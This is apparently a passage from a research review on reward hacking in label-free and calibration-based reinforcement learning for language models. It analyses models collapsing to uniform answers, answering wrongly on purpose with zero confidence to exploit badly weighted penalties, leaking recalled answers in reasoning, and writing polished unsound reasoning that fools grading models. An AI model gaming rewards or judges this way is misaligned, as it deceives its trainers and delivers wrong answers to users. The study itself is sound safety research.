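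Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually and held up longest. He et al. argue that self-certainty, which compares each distribution with a uniform one, pushes the model less hard than maximising probability directly. Majority voting depends only on final answers, so short or repetitive text earns no reward by itself. But a model that answers "1" to every question always agrees with itself and gets the full reward, and some label-free runs have ended that way.

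Which reward lasts longest depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that self-certainty caused a complete collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions, where majority voting also failed. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on mathematics, stayed stable with majority voting, and it still collapsed with self-certainty after about 200 steps. To prevent gaming, Intuitor's developers had proposed measuring self-certainty with the model in training rather than a frozen copy. Both later studies measured it that way, so this precaution can't be enough.

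Stopping training early would avoid the worst of the decline in accuracy. But the reward is still rising when accuracy starts to fall, so developers need at least some questions with known answers to tell when to stop.

### Why small training sets can avoid collapse

He and colleagues repeated majority-vote training with sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, while sets of 512 or more led to reward hacking. They checked the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. Less training can't explain why the smaller sets were stable, because the model saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times.

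The researchers suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes that don't affect its general behaviour. After 600 training steps, a model trained on 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from its starting point as one trained on 32. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 contest was also stable. The researchers therefore recommend label-free rewards for adapting a model to a small, specialised test set.

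But stable training doesn't make the answers right. In another run, He and colleagues chose 32 training problems on which the model's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. Scores on two other benchmarks rose, but after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32 problems, and the model's confidence in those answers had grown. This failure matters most when users need answers to the training questions themselves.

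Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of size as a race. Take $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and let $z_i$ measure how strongly the model leans towards one answer on problem $i$. Majority-vote training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\,\overline{F}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the average push towards the answer the model already prefers, $\overline{F}$ is the mean of that push over all problems, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a bias that all the problems share. The left-hand term makes the model more confident in its separate answer to each problem, and the right-hand term moves the model towards the same answer on every problem.

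If the preferred answers are evenly balanced, $\overline{F}$ starts at zero, but chance in sampling soon moves it away from zero. The imbalance grows while the model is still unsure of its answers. Adding problems slows the left-hand term but not the right-hand one, so the shared bias has more time to dominate. In simulations where the model started with a 62% preference on each problem and $\lambda$ was 0.1, collapse set in at about 536 problems. Ding chose the starting preference and $\lambda$, so the closeness of this figure to He and colleagues' threshold isn't a confirmation.

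Stronger evidence came from a small transformer trained to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. When Ding built the network so that it could not have a shared bias, it never collapsed. Putting the bias back restored the collapse. Forecasts based on the network before reinforcement learning were less reliable, matching the outcome in only 71% of cases.

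Ding proposes a bonus for keeping answers evenly spread across each batch. In the simulations, a large enough bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. The bonus also stopped the transformer from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

### Checking the majority answer

Other remedies try to catch wrong majority answers before the model trains on them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks candidate answers with an external tool. The paper illustrates how a wrong but popular answer gains votes from round to round, and how the check can overturn it.

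*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. This helps when the majority is weak, but a model's samples can also agree strongly on a wrong answer, as with B after four rounds in the example above. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for how reliable each vote is when the model draws only a few samples. Such a small set may not show which answer the model gives most often.

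*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) proposes obtaining true answers for selected questions. In tests on Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini models, an idealised "Oracle" method of selecting the questions greatly reduced collapse, but Phi's training could still collapse without a penalty for drifting from the original model.

He et al. conclude that label-free training can't scale far without checks outside the model. A program that runs code or verifies a proof is as reliable for a strong model as for a weak one, whereas a confidence reward changes along with the model it scores. Such checks also take little computation when a solution is much easier to verify than to find. For example, a program can test a proposed integral numerically at a few points. Unlabelled text can also provide a check if the model has to predict what comes next. This argument rests mainly on how the rewards work, and it is less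 useful for questions whose answers no program or text can settle.

### Calibration rewards that pay for wrong answers

A reference answer prevents a model from earning full reward for confident errors, but it doesn't remove every loophole. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a badly weighted calibration penalty can reward a model for getting questions wrong on purpose.

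Take a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus $k$ times the squared error of the stated confidence. With $k = 1$, this is RLCR. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\left[1 - k(1-p)^2\right] - (1-p)\,k\,p^2 = p - kp(1-p)$$

Suppose $k = 2$ and the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it gives its best answer and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12. If it instead gives an answer that is sure to be wrong and reports zero confidence, its confidence is perfectly accurate, so it incurs no penalty and earns 0.

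| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, $k = 1$ | Honest attempt, $k = 2$ | Deliberate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0 |

The honest reward factors into $p(1 - k + kp)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below $1 - 1/k$. With $k = 2$, a deliberate error gets a higher reward than an honest answer on every question where the model has less than an even chance of being right. With $k = 1$, the honest reward is $p^2$, which is never negative and rises with $p$, so the incentive to make deliberate errors disappears, as it does for any smaller positive weight.

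Tan and colleagues generalise this to any reward that pays $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one at stated confidence $c$. They set three conditions:

1. As confidence rises, the reward for a right answer must not fall and the reward for a wrong one must not rise.
2. Reporting the true probability must give the highest expected reward.
3. The expected reward for honest reporting must not fall as the chance of being right rises.

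The second condition ties the slopes of the two functions together. The expected reward $pf(c) + (1-p)g(c)$ can peak at $c = p$ only if

$$p f'(p) + (1-p)g'(p) = 0$$

Because of this, when we differentiate the honest reward $pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, the slope terms cancel and leave $f(p) - g(p)$. The third condition therefore requires the reward for a right answer to be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ doesn't fall and $g$ doesn't rise as confidence increases, we only need to check this at zero confidence. The squared penalty gives a reward of $1 - k$ for a right answer there and 0 for a wrong one, so $k$ can't exceed 1.

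As Damani and colleagues pointed out, a logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it fails this check at any weight. Limiting the range of confidence can fix this. With a weight of $1/\ln 202$, the conditions hold for any confidence above 1/203.

### Do models find the loophole?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent on HotpotQA questions with some source paragraphs removed.

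| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Squared penalty, $k = 1$ | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Squared penalty, $k = 2$ | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Logarithmic penalty, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With $k = 2$, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory predicts. Late in training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. That may be a good response when the model can't answer a question, but it also replaced many answers that would have been right.

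On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy with $k = 2$ fell to almost zero. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the loophole was the same, but accuracy on hard questions was 31.9%, close to the 32.3% reached with the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues do not establish when a model will exploit the loophole.

One possible reason is that models rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled responses from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5. Training can reinforce only what the model samples, so confidence values it seldom states get very small updates.

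This habit also weakens well-designed rewards. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on Minerva than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training, its calibration error shrank, but its confidence didn't become better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its confidence had moved between a few high values, which was enough to improve the average.

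To address this, Wang and colleagues first teach the model to express a wider range of confidence. They train it to state a figure halfway between its success rate on the question and the result of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If it succeeds 30% of the time, a right answer gets 0.65 and a wrong one 0.15. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, this improved calibration and kept accuracy about the same. But if models miss the loophole because they rarely express low confidence, making low confidence more common could help them find it, so the penalty's weight would matter even more.

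The rewards that meet Tan and colleagues' conditions have also been tested on three small models and up to four datasets. Accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the correctness reward. But meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training. One reward that satisfies all of them reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% for correctness alone.

### Reasoning that gives the answer away

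If the reward is instead the probability of the reference answer, a chain of thought can raise that probability by stating the answer or hinting at it without deriving it. The model doesn't see the reference answer while it writes, so it can do this only with an answer that it guesses or recalls.

Suppose a model cannot work out which of four options is correct. It can leave the question open, or it can write "so it must be" and a random option, to which it then assigns a probability of 0.97. If it has memorised the answer, it can write that instead of a random option.

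| Reward | Leaves it open | States a guess, on average | States a recalled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Logarithm of probability | −1.39 | −3.46 | −0.03 |

If the reward is the probability the model gives the correct answer, guessing gains nothing on average, and using the logarithm of that probability discourages guessing. Neither reward discourages the model from immediately stating an answer it recalls, without reasoning. RLPR averages probabilities over the answer's tokens, which might add another weakness, since a chain of thought could raise the average by rehearsing phrases common in reference answers.

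These arguments come from the formulas, while the measurements come from related settings. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that could see the correct answer wrote chains of thought, and other models learned to imitate them. In one comparison, the imitators stated the correct answer within the first fifth of their reasoning 48.7% of the time, versus 36.5% for models that had learned from chains written without the answer. In a second comparison, the rates were 45.2% and 35.8%. Seeing the answer made the example chains shorter, but the models trained on them wrote longer responses and scored worse. The other models also often stated the answer early, so an early answer doesn't prove a leak.

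*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trained one model to write hints for solving problems. The hint writer could have solved each problem itself and put the answer in the hint, but this leakage was rare. A language model judge found the answer in 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of problems had at least one such hint.

These rates depend on how researchers detect leaks. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) looks for the earliest point where the correct answer appears in the reasoning. For AIME problems, it searches for the number itself. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* avoids exact matching because a short answer such as 12 can appear in the text by coincidence.

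*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them, and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the rewriting reveals too much about the answer. The penalty applies if the perplexity a judge model assigns to the correct answer falls by more than a set fraction after the rewriting.

This method suits questions better than chains of thought. A good derivation should also make the correct answer much more predictable, so the method would penalize sound reasoning too. The sufficiency test is a better fit for chains of thought. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from a chain and had another model work it out from the rest. But they tried this test only alongside an outcome reward, not a probability reward.

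### Judges that reward persuasive reasoning

Developers can also reward the reasoning directly by having a model grade it. This could catch lucky answers and leaks, but training then favours whatever the grader accepts, including text that is merely persuasive.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of sound reasoning chains, 10% of clumsy unsound ones and 40% of polished unsound ones. On a hard question, a model's honest attempts are sound 20% of the time and clumsy and unsound otherwise, so the judge accepts 26% of them. If the model always writes polished unsound chains instead, the judge accepts 40%. The judge accepts honest attempts more often only if more than 37.5% of them are sound. As with the calibration loophole, the incentive to write polished unsound chains is strongest on hard questions.

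Also requiring a correct answer reduces this incentive. If sound chains always reach the right answer and unsound ones do so a fifth of the time, honest attempts earn about 0.20 and polished but unsound ones earn 0.08. But a recalled answer with polished working would still score highly, and Sun and colleagues found that judges often overlook flaws in the reasoning when the answer is right.

Adding more training questions doesn't solve the problem if the judge is consistently biased. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors of one learned reward model shared a direction across questions, so they didn't cancel out, whereas majority-vote errors did. The effect was small at the start of training, when the average update had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update from true labels. They didn't train a model on this reward to see whether the gap grew.

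He and colleagues did observe a model gaming a judge. They trained two Qwen3 base models on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, and had each model grade its own solutions. Around step 200, the grades became less accurate as the model found solutions that it wrongly accepted. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout. Self-grading also worked much better than a reward for certainty.

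The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of two grading prompts, while an instruction-trained version learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%. He and colleagues present this as a step towards outside checks, but the model was still grading itself. Checking a Countdown solution takes only a little arithmetic, so the recovery is weak evidence that the method would work for grading a proof or a medical explanation.

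The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence. A detailed marking scheme for each problem, like those Mang and colleagues used, can supply some of that evidence. But theirs came from a stronger model, and that help isn't available for problems that no existing model can solve.
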